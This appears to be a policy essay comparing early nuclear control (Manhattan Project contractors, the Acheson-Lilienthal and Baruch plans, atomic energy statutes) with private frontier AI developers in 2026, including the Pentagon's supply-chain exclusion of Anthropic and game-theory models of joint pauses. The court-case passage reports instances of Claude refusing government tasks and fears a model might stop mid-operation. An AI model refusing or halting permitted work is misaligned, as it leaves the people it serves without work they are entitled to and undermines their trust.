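# Private AI Companies and State Nuclear Programmes: How Commercial Development Affects International Control

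## How the atomic bomb and frontier AI came to be built

An international control regime is the set of rules, institutions and checks that states use to jointly limit a technology. The best-known example concerns nuclear energy. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check those states' accounts of nuclear material and visit their plants to make sure the material is used only for peaceful purposes. These checks are called safeguards. Two other treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, but only the chemical weapons treaty has an inspectorate.

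Proposals to model AI oversight on nuclear oversight have multiplied since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Klyman and Piliero (2024) mention two early ones in *AI and the A-bomb*. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants. The comparison is an obvious one because both technologies are dual-use (they have civilian and military uses) and could do harm on a very large scale.

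Very different organisations built the atomic bomb and frontier AI. The United States government ordered, paid for and owned the programme that made the first atomic bombs, and kept it secret. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable available, raise money from investors, compete with one another and sell access to customers around the world. Does that difference help or hinder a government that wants to turn a technological lead into international controls?

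A lead, in this sense, is the period in which one country's developers can do what rivals cannot yet do. The American lead in atomic weapons lasted from the summer of 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Rivals may accept limits on a technology they do not yet have if the leading country accepts limits on its own, but this offer loses value as they catch up. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), argued that a project far enough ahead of all others could use its advantage to set up a single decision-making order for the world. One of his historical cases was the American nuclear monopoly, which the United States offered in 1946 to give up to an international agency. Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), emphasised preparation, arguing that a world that has already used advanced AI to build strong defences need not be at the mercy of a dangerous system that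 arrives later.

Either argument needs somebody who can commit the technology to a joint arrangement. In 1945 that somebody was easy to find.

### A state programme with private contractors

The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, with British and Canadian help. General Leslie Groves ran it for the Army from September 1942. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work*, it employed 130,000 workers at its peak, comparable to the car industry's workforce, and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Most Americans first heard of it after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Brookings's *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* itemises the spending by site up to December 1945 and gives a lower total of $1.89 billion, or about $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. By comparison, the country spent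 $64 billion on tanks, also in 1996 dollars.

Very little of the money went on designing the bombs. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated each site's share of the spending from the same figures on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists worked out the designs, accounted for 4 per cent. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which housed the big uranium plants, took 63 per cent, and the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State took 21 per cent. Making the bomb was mainly a matter of building and running factories, and Groves turned to industry to do it.

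The most important company he recruited was DuPont, a Delaware explosives and chemicals maker whose executives were reluctant to take the job. In the autumn of 1942 they sent some of their best engineers to review the research for a week. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, the engineers estimated that regular plutonium production might begin in 1945 if every assumption turned out well, and that even then the odds were poor. The executives still agreed to take the job, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History attributes to a call from President Roosevelt.

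DuPont refused any profit on the contract because its leaders feared that the company would again be called a merchant of death, as it had been after the First World War. The government covered its costs and paid a fee of one dollar. DuPont gave the government all patent rights from the project, and in return the government indemnified the company against losses and liabilities. DuPont's managers did insist on complete control of the work. The company designed and built a reactor at Oak Ridge, then designed, built and ran the reactors and separation plants at Hanford, the largest single construction project of the war.

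Other firms worked on uranium. Staff biographies at the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History place Carbide and Carbon Chemicals, a subsidiary of Union Carbide, at K-25, the Oak Ridge plant that enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion. They also place Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Kodak, at Y-12, which enriched it with electromagnets. Companies ran the programme's three most expensive plants, K-25, Y-12 and Hanford, which together took 73 per cent of its spending by the Brookings figures, so the bomb was not a purely governmental project.

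The companies had nothing to sell. DuPont could not market plutonium or license the process to a foreign buyer, and its shareholders stood to gain only a dollar. The firm did have some bargaining power, because it could leave. In September 1945 its managers were already asking Groves to find a replacement, and the next year the company withdrew despite a plea from the Secretary of War. The plants stayed where they were, and General Electric took them over. When the government wanted DuPont back in 1950 to build reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina, the company's president, Crawford Greenewalt, asked for full responsibility for them and for a letter from President Truman confirming the project's importance to national security. Both conditions concerned how the company would do the job, and neither gave it a say over whether the United States could trade the product away.

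### From state ownership to licences

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* turned this wartime arrangement into U.S. law. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission of five members and made it the exclusive owner of every facility that could produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Commission also took title to all plutonium and enriched uranium, with compensation for private owners. Laboratories could hold some of this material with permission but could not own any. The Act revoked patents on inventions useful solely for weapons or for producing the material, again with compensation. Private companies could still operate the Commission's plants under contract if they reported on their work, submitted to frequent inspection and did not subcontract without permission.

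The Act barred the Commission from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also provided that any later treaty, or any international agreement approved by Congress, would override conflicting parts of the Act. A president who negotiated international control in 1946 would have had to win over the Senate or Congress, but would not have had to persuade or buy out private owners, because the state owned the plants that made bomb material.

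That position lasted eight years. By 1954 Congress wanted private money in nuclear power, and the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed companies to own reactors under licence, but not the fuel. Under each licence, the United States kept title at all times to "special nuclear material", the new name for plutonium and enriched uranium. Reactor operators in effect rented their fuel from the Commission, which charged for its use, kept a right to recapture it, and could distribute it only on terms that would stop a user from building a weapon. Liability had also reversed since DuPont's contract, and the licensee now had to hold the government harmless from any damage the material caused.

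In 1964, the United States ended mandatory federal ownership of special nuclear material. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) said that federal ownership was no longer appropriate for a growing civilian industry. A closing section of the law he was signing, the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (U.S. Congress, 1964), preserved the government's existing authority to regulate nuclear material and plants, and to attach guarantees and security safeguards to exports.

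Congress also changed the general statement of purpose in the 1954 Act. According to the notes to the U.S. Code at CustomsMobile, the added words extended government control to nuclear material "whether owned by the Government or others". One aim of that control was to keep the government able to make and enforce agreements with other nations on nuclear material and atomic weapons. Congress had noticed that private ownership might interfere with arms control, so it kept the government's powers over the material even as it gave up title to it.

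This is the best nuclear precedent for the view that a government can bind itself by treaty over a technology it does not own, but the timing weakens it considerably. When the Commission admitted companies to the field, it already had the plants, the records, the inspectors and the legal right to refuse. In 1964 it did not have to impose licences on firms that had been selling plutonium for years.

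### The AI industry at the end of 2026

AI has had no such period of state monopoly. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. The leading American developers at the end of 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. The best-known European developer is Mistral AI in Paris. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States and China together account for more than two thirds of the world's supply of AI computing power, so the industry is concentrated in two countries even though many firms compete within it.

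Some of these companies' accounts are public, whereas the bomb project's existence was secret. Anthropic filed the prospectus for a share sale in October 2026, and Nolan (2026) reported its figures in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first six months of 2026. The net loss for those six months was $80.7 billion. Most of it, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), reflects a rise in the value of bonds that holders can convert into Anthropic shares. The operating loss was $693 million.

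The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts third-quarter 2026 revenue at $10 billion for OpenAI, citing an unnamed source, and about $17 billion for Anthropic, but notes that the two companies calculate revenue differently. OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, against $567 million at Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier.

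Frontier AI companies sell to a very wide range of customers. PYMNTS reports that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying users, or 8.5 per cent of the people who use it each week, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue in the year to September 2026. Economists call a technology of this kind general-purpose because, like electricity or computing, it is used across most of an economy. A government that restricts such a product also restricts many businesses that have nothing to do with weapons.

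Investors, lenders and customers pay for the work, and some companies fill more than one of these roles. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's computing services and about $114.5 billion on Google's, which makes Google its shareholder, supplier and rival. Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade, and many of these commitments fall due whether or not it uses the capacity. Other firms are raising money on a similar scale. The Arizona Daily Star reports that Meta is seeking up to $95 billion from a share issue and that SpaceX has agreed a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers.

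The whole Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in 2012 dollars, by Wellerstein's conversion. Even after adjusting for inflation since then, the computing commitments of a single AI company are more than ten times as large, though they are promises spread over ten years, while the Manhattan Project spent its money in about four.

| | Manhattan Project | Frontier AI companies | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
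| Spending | $1.89 billion, 1942–1945 (about $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars) | Over $500 billion in commitments by Anthropic over a decade (October 2026) | Brookings; Daily Sabah |
| Sales | None | OpenAI $10 billion, Anthropic about $17 billion (July–September 2026) | The Straits Times |
| People | 130,000 workers at the wartime peak | About 100 million paying ChatGPT users (November 2026) | Department of Energy; PYMNTS |
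| Owner of the product | United States government | The companies | Department of Energy; Daily Sabah |

Control over the companies is private too. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must legally weigh a public purpose against profit, and an independent body elects most of its board. Under the plan for the share sale, a majority of the seven co-founders will direct a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on key matters. The company says that concentrated control reduces the risks of AI, and it may be right. For diplomats, the arrangement means that a few founders will hold a position that in 1946 belonged to five commissioners whom the President appointed and the Senate confirmed.

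### How scholars use the nuclear comparison

Researchers still use the nuclear comparison, even though the two technologies had such different starting points. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched academic databases, preprints and policy reports for works on AI risk or governance that explicitly draw on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She found 43 and sorted them by the problem they address.

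One group of studies covers the early years of the bomb. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the period from 1944 to 1951 and concluded that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, though the support may be tenuous and cynical. A second group applies ideas from nuclear strategy to AI. The closest parallel is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure would deter any state from a bid for dominance. A third group considers whether AI needs its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and most of this work stresses how badly the model fits. The newest studies examine how domestic regulators oversee nuclear power rather than diplomacy. Hatz finds these the most hopeful, since a national regulator can adapt methods that already work,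 such as requiring operators to prove that a risk stays below a set threshold.

The same objections recur across the 43 works. AI is software, while nuclear material is physical. AI changes faster, outsiders have more trouble monitoring it, and no AI event has alarmed governments as Hiroshima did. Private industry dominates AI, whereas the state controlled early nuclear work. Klyman and Piliero list similar differences and conclude that they matter more than the similarities.

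Hatz replies that we can learn from the differences in an analogy. If a policy worked for nuclear material but would fail for AI, it is useful to know why. Her best example is inspection. Researchers who tried to apply nuclear verification to AI found that inspectors cannot count software as they count uranium, so several of them turned to the advanced chips that run AI models, which are physical objects from a small number of suppliers. She adds that nuclear history provides a vocabulary for strategic problems and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because statesmen once took equally ambitious ones seriously.

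The reply answers the view that a list of differences ends the discussion, but it does less to show that the lessons are right. Hatz included a work in her review only if it engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI, so most of her sample comes from people who had already found the comparison useful. Drawing lessons from a difference also requires describing it correctly. Companies ran Hanford, so "the state built the bomb and companies build AI" is a poor starting point. A more accurate difference is that the companies at Hanford and Oak Ridge had no ownership rights and no customers, and that private ownership came later, through a licensing system already in place.

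Hatz notes that Zaidi and Dafoe also worry about drawing conclusions from a single case. The chemical industry offers another case, at least for the role of companies, because private firms owned the plants long before diplomats began to negotiate a chemical weapons ban that included inspections.

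## What a government can offer or command when companies own the technology

A government that signs an arms control treaty makes promises about what people in its territory will do. It can keep those promises by giving orders to its own staff if it owns the technology, but if companies own it, the government needs legal power over them or enough money to buy the technology. A government with neither can only pass on the companies' assurances, and a rival state has little reason to make concessions in return.

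In 1946 the United States government owned its bombs, plants and bomb material, and offered to hand them to an international agency, but the Soviet Union refused. State ownership let the government make the offer, but it was not enough to secure international control.

### What the United States offered in 1946

In January 1946, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to lead a committee on the control of atomic energy. Acheson left the drafting to a board of consultants under David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power producer. The board included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Atomic Archive, 1946) also lists two businessmen as members, Charles Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto and Chester Barnard.

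*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive), which the board finished in March, starts from the belief that inspection alone would fail. If countries may lawfully mine uranium and run large reactors for peaceful purposes, an inspector has to work out what the managers intend. The board therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own and run the dangerous parts of the industry. Anyone else who did this work would be breaking the rules, whatever their motive.

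The Acheson-Lilienthal Report counted an activity as dangerous if it helped solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: finding the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and building the weapon. Under its plan, the Authority would do all uranium and thorium mining, own the refineries and stockpiles, and take over plants like those at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It would also research atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to know if a discovery made some harmless activity dangerous.

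Nations and companies could keep the rest. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine and run small research reactors. With some supervision, they could also build power stations of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, using fuel leased from the Authority. This fuel would be "denatured", meaning mixed with an isotope that made it hard to use in a bomb. The board estimated that each kilowatt from such a station would require about one kilowatt from the dangerous plants that made its fuel, so roughly half of all nuclear power could be open to competition. A country that diverted the fuel from one station might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

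Denaturing was a weak point. Without it, the power stations on the "safe" list would have looked much less safe. *International Control of Powerful Technology* recounts that General Groves and several scientists attacked the idea soon after the report came out, and that later experience did not support it.

The board had considered giving the Authority a monopoly over everything but decided to leave room for companies, even though the state owned nearly everything that mattered. Its members thought a total monopoly would upset American industrial practice and lose the public support that the plan needed. They also expected the Authority to arrange licences and leases with governments, so that it would not have to deal directly with private firms.

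### Private mines and the Baruch Plan

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did not want merely to deliver somebody else's report, so he changed it. One change concerned mines, most of which the government did not own.

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed that summer, gave the government title to bomb material but not to uranium in private ground. A company needed a licence to transfer ore after mining it. The government could take deposits, but it had to pay for them. The board had asked how the Authority should compensate people whose reserves it took over, but had left the answer for later. Two of Baruch's advisers, the mining executive Fred Searls and the banker John Hancock, disliked the idea of an international agency owning mines.

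Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), is consistent with their doubts. He still wanted the Authority to manage the plants that made dangerous quantities of bomb material and to own what they produced. For uranium and thorium, he asked only that the Authority bring supplies under its "dominion", with arrangements that could vary by deposit. He wanted as little interference as possible with existing "private, corporate and state relationships" beyond what control required. Zaidi and Dafoe mention the wish to protect private industry as one possible reason for his changes, alongside personal vanity and caution about a Soviet breach. This is too little evidence to blame mine owners for the plan's failure, but the American offer did become vaguer where it affected private property.

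Other governments also objected to international ownership of the mines. A record at the National Library of New Zealand describes a United Nations debate in which the Indian delegate, Mrs Pandit, refused to accept it for atomic raw materials while oil stayed in private hands without international control. She thought free inspection and control of production would be enough.

### Stages, vetoes and foreign control

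The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that the United States share its secrets in stages. It would first release a limited amount of theoretical information, so that delegates at the United Nations could judge the plan. Once governments had ratified a charter and the Authority existed, the United States would share its knowledge of raw materials, because control of these had to come first. Knowledge of weapons could wait until the Authority began its own weapons research. The report left the dates for giving up Oak Ridge, Hanford, Los Alamos and the bombs to negotiation. It also reassured American readers that some of these facilities would stay on American soil throughout the transition, so the country would be in a good position if the plan broke down.

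Baruch set firmer conditions. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when a control system was working and governments had agreed on the punishments for cheating. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Each state would punish violators under its own law, and the veto would remain.

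The dispute over the veto took up much of the negotiation, but it probably mattered less than the order of the stages. Acheson and the Commerce Secretary, Henry Wallace, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could act against it, by war if necessary, whatever happened in the Security Council. The order of the stages determined who took the risks. Baruch's plan began with a survey of uranium supplies, which would have made the Soviet Union reveal its deposits while the United States gave up little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the Americans could have collected the information and then left. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

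Soviet leaders also objected to foreigners running or inspecting their industry. Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet territory, where inspectors might have located targets for an American attack. D. V. Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling agency to be American in practice. Gromyko told the Security Council in March 1947 that such an agency could interfere in the economic life of other countries. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable.

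On 30 December 1946 the United Nations commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The vote achieved nothing without Soviet consent. The Soviet state owned all its heavy industry, so no company could have prevented Stalin from accepting the plan, but he preferred to build a bomb. A government that owns the technology can keep its promises more easily, but it may still be unwilling to make them.

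Congress had restricted what American negotiators could say. The board had argued that delegates needed to learn some facts that were still secret before they could judge a system of safeguards, but the 1946 Act barred the sharing of industrial information. Anyone who passed on "restricted data" about weapons, bomb material or nuclear power with intent to injure the United States risked life imprisonment or death. A treaty could override the ban on sharing, but negotiators had to explain the technology before anyone would ratify one.

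Congress later loosened the rule with *Public Law 235* (U.S. Congress, 1951), which allowed some restricted data to go to other countries after a presidential decision and notice to a congressional committee. With some exceptions, *42 USC 2161* (U.S. Code) still bars exchanging such data without international safeguards. A president can therefore control a technology through the executive branch but lack permission to describe it to a treaty partner.

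### Procurement and the Anthropic dispute

The United States government does not own the leading AI models. Without a new law regulating developers, a president who wanted to limit them would have to use contracts or older economic statutes. Contracts are the mildest of these tools. The government can choose its suppliers and set conditions, and a company that dislikes the conditions can decline the work. The government can then refuse to buy from that company and tell its contractors to do the same.

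On 3 March 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, decided to bar Anthropic's products from the supply chain of his department, which the administration calls the Department of War. He did so under two separate laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic had insisted on keeping some contractual limits on the government's use of its models and had spoken publicly about its concerns. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reported that the Pentagon wanted to use the models for autonomous weapons and surveillance.

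The two laws define a supply chain risk differently, and the difference decided the court cases. Section 3252 of Title 10, which governs the armed forces, covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it. Anthropic challenged the first designation before a federal judge in California and the second before the Court of Appeals in Washington, D.C.

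The California judge ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and calling the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A permanent injunction now blocks the designation.

The appeals court, however, ruled for the government on 25 September, by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains the reasoning. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with ClaudeGov, the version of its model for government use, after delivery. The majority thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also relied on cases in which Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later fixed those problems.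 The judges found it reasonable for the Department to worry that people could die if a model stopped carrying out tasks during an operation. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, they also decided that the order was issued because Anthropic refused a contract term, and was unconnected to its public advocacy. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

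The court withheld its judgment for seven days so that Anthropic could ask the full court to rehear the case. The Department had set itself a deadline of 30 September to stop working with the company. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling, but the second designation remained in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the decision may let agencies use the 2018 law against other American suppliers whose terms conflict with the government's aims.

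The penalty was serious, but neither designation required Anthropic to retrain Claude, accept the disputed uses or stop selling to other customers. The dispute was also the reverse of arms control, because the government wanted fewer limits on a model and the company wanted to keep them. A firm in Anthropic's position might welcome a treaty that banned some military uses. The case still shows that a large customer can exclude a developer without gaining control of it, even with a sympathetic court.

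Procurement is most useful to a treaty partner when the government's promise concerns its own forces. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither needed a company's consent, because each could tell his own armed forces what to buy and how to use it. Procurement is much less useful for limiting AI training, because a developer with enough private customers can ignore the government's purchasing conditions.

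### Orders, licences and emergencies

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the government more power than procurement does, because companies cannot simply refuse. It lets the President put defence orders ahead of a company's other business, allocate scarce materials and facilities, and collect information about industry. In October 2023, President Biden used the information power in an executive order that made AI developers report on their largest training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

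A president could use this power again to give a treaty partner figures on American training runs, if the law on trade secrets allowed it. An order to stop training would have a weaker legal basis, because Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for national defence. A government lawyer could argue that the power to allocate chips includes the power to keep them from a particular project, but a company with billions of dollars at stake would surely challenge that in court.

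The US Commerce Department can require a licence to export chips, software and technical knowledge, and can refuse to grant one. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have extended this requirement to the parameters of the most advanced closed models, but the next administration withdrew it in May. The US government could use its export powers to promise a partner access to chips, or to join the partner in withholding them from a third country. These powers would not stop a company in California from training a larger model for American customers.

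Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions and property with a foreign interest, which could cut a developer off from investors or customers abroad within days. But the Act is a poor basis for taking over a domestic business. When President Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he had no authority to do so without Congress.

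All these powers are also unreliable from a partner's point of view, because a president can cancel most orders as easily as he issued them. The reporting rule of 2023, for example, lasted only about fifteen months. The Soviet Union doubted in 1946 whether the United States would complete a staged transfer, and a government that relied on executive orders today would raise the same doubts after every election.

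### Buying or seizing a company

If Congress agreed, the government could buy a frontier developer or take it by law, in which case the Fifth Amendment would require just compensation. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also provided for compensation, but the government had little private property to pay for. A government that acquired Anthropic would also have to decide how to handle the company's computing commitments and its ties to Amazon and Google.

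Buying the AI companies would bring Washington closest to its position in 1946. As owner, it could halt a training run, open the records to inspectors or transfer a model to a joint agency. It could still offer only what belonged to the companies it had bought. It could not recall open weights, which anyone may already have copied, or force researchers to stay. When DuPont left Hanford, General Electric could take over the reactors because much of the knowledge was built into the plant. An AI lab that lost its researchers would keep its present models but might struggle to build the next one.

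Valuation, legislation and lawsuits could use up much of a short lead, and the government's offer is worth most while the lead lasts. The government could speed this up by paying companies generously, but that would reward those that had pushed ahead fastest.

### What Beijing can command

China's leading developers are private companies too, but their government has more ways to make them obey. A 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Since August 2023, the government has also required many companies to pass a security assessment before they offer generative AI to the public. State investors take small stakes that carry special rights. In 2021 one acquired 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. Regulators can also act quickly. In November 2020 they stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days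 before trading was due to begin.

A Chinese developer that resisted an order would have little chance of a victory like Anthropic's in California, so Beijing could probably carry out a limit on training sooner than Washington could. But Beijing would still depend on firms that compete with one another, raise their own money and know more about their models than officials do. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and several Chinese companies have published open weights that no ministry can withdraw.

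A government with stronger command over its companies is not necessarily a better treaty partner. If it can impose a limit overnight, it can lift it just as quickly, and few public records would reveal the change. In the United States, anyone, including officials in Beijing, can follow the Defense Department's dispute with its supplier through court filings and law firms' bulletins. The United States would have more trouble putting a treaty limit into effect, but once the limit was law, it might also have more trouble dropping it unnoticed.

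### A state project or an international monopoly

Some proposals would give the state a much larger role from the start. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI at least as capable as people across all mental tasks. It asked Congress to allow multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and asked the Defense Department to give AI items its highest supply priority.

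The commission's proposal differed from the Manhattan Project because its contracts would have paid private companies to go faster without taking their models into public ownership. Washington might have spent heavily and still had nothing to hand to an international agency. The commission also wanted to win a race, and it did not present the programme as a step towards joint control.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object to such a programme on strategic grounds. They argue that rivals would see an American bid for AI dominance as a threat to their survival and would try to stop it by spying, by cyberattacks on training runs and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres. Huge data centres are hard to hide, so a project meant to secure a lead could leave that lead open to attack.

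The nuclear record gives this argument limited support. Zaidi and Dafoe describe American generals and journalists who wanted to attack the Soviet bomb programme before it succeeded, and even Bertrand Russell favoured threatening war. The United States did not attack. It had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 a year later, it did not know where many of the targets were, and its people were tired of war. Many officials were also too confident of their lead to feel much urgency. To sabotage an AI project, a rival would have to be alarmed, well informed and willing to risk a wider conflict.

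If Chinese leaders believed that an American company was about to give the United States permanent dominance, they would have similar reasons to interfere as they would with a state programme. Openly announcing a state programme would mainly make American intentions clearer.

Sharing the technology might reduce that fear. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare several arrangements, including an international monopoly like the one many people favoured in the early nuclear years. They expect a monopoly to need less intrusive monitoring than letting each state develop AI under agreed limits. The Acheson-Lilienthal board had made a similar argument about mines and reactors, on the grounds that inspectors can detect a forbidden activity more easily than the misuse of a permitted one.

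Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that a monopoly could erode national sovereignty, and they think it is too early to say whether it is more feasible than the alternatives. They also find no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, which is a reason for caution about even the less ambitious proposals to restrict AI.

Under the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy, the United States could have transferred Oak Ridge and Hanford without shareholders' approval. Before a joint agency could hold a similar monopoly on AI, Washington and Beijing would each have to acquire private companies or force them to give up their most advanced work. Acquiring them would require setting a price for some of the most valuable companies in the world. The 1946 planners also faced a pricing problem, since they had not worked out what to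 pay for a uranium mine.

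## Competition between developers and the difficulty of joint restraint

Short of buying its AI companies, a government could try to get them to hold back together. The United States did not need this kind of coordination in 1946, because it had one bomb programme and an order to stop it would have ended all American work on the bomb. At the end of 2026 five leading American companies are competing to build the best models, and if one stops, the other four can take its customers and hire its researchers.

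Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory in which two players each choose what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

### Two companies and a penalty

Suppose Company A and Company B can each pause or continue development. The invented scores below combine what each company earns with what it could lose if the technology goes wrong.

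| | B pauses | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A carries on | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

Companies A and B both prefer a joint pause, which is worth 3 to each, to a race, which is worth 1 to each. But A can't control what B does. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by carrying on, because it can win B's customers. If B carries on, A gets nothing by pausing and 1 by carrying on. A does better by carrying on in both cases, and so does B, so they race.

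Now suppose that a law takes 2 points from any company that carries on. A company that carries on then gets 2 if the other pauses and −1 if the other also carries on. A company that pauses gets 3 and 0 in the same two cases, so both companies pause. If the government caught every offender, any penalty above 1 would be enough. If it caught only half of them, the penalty would have to be above 2.

Companies can sometimes restrain themselves without a law if they face the same choice repeatedly. A can promise to pause for as long as B does, and to race for ever once B cheats. With these scores, the threat works if each company sees more than a one-in-three chance of another round. The threat is much weaker if the winner of one round might win for good. If cheating on a paused rival were worth 10 instead of 4, the chance of another round would have to be above 78 per cent. Promises between the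 leading AI companies are harder to trust because these companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which could make an early lead permanent.

### From two companies to five

A foreign government that signs a treaty with the United States needs every American developer to keep to it. If each developer complies with probability p, and their decisions are independent, all n of them comply with probability pⁿ. If p is 0.95, the probability of full compliance is 0.95 for a single state programme, about 0.77 for five companies and about 0.60 for ten. For five companies to match the state programme, p would have to be about 0.99.

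The number of rivals also matters to companies that have no wish to cheat. Suppose a company fears the technology enough that it would rather pause if its rivals do, and that pausing is its better choice whenever the chance of them all pausing is above one half. If it has one rival, which it thinks is 80 per cent likely to pause, it will pause. If it has four such rivals, each deciding independently, and a single defector is enough to ruin the pause, the chance that all four hold back is only 41 per cent, so it will carry on.

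Real companies do not decide independently, which can raise or lower the chance that all of them comply. If the five always kept or broke their promise together, that chance would be 0.95. A law that covered them all would push them in that direction, and so might powerful shareholders. Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, and Amazon and Google both have large investments in Anthropic. But each company that pauses makes it more profitable for the rest to carry on. If no two companies ever cheated at the same time, the chance that all five complied would fall to 0.75. Companies that copy one another also create a danger that these figures do not show, because the first violation may set off the others, and the treaty partner would then face five at once.

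The formula also counts every company equally, although a violation by a developer two years behind the leaders would matter much less.

### Companies that paused alone

Anthropic used to promise that it would stop developing stronger models if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The same logic applies in the payoff table, where a company can pause without losing its place only if it is well ahead of its rivals.

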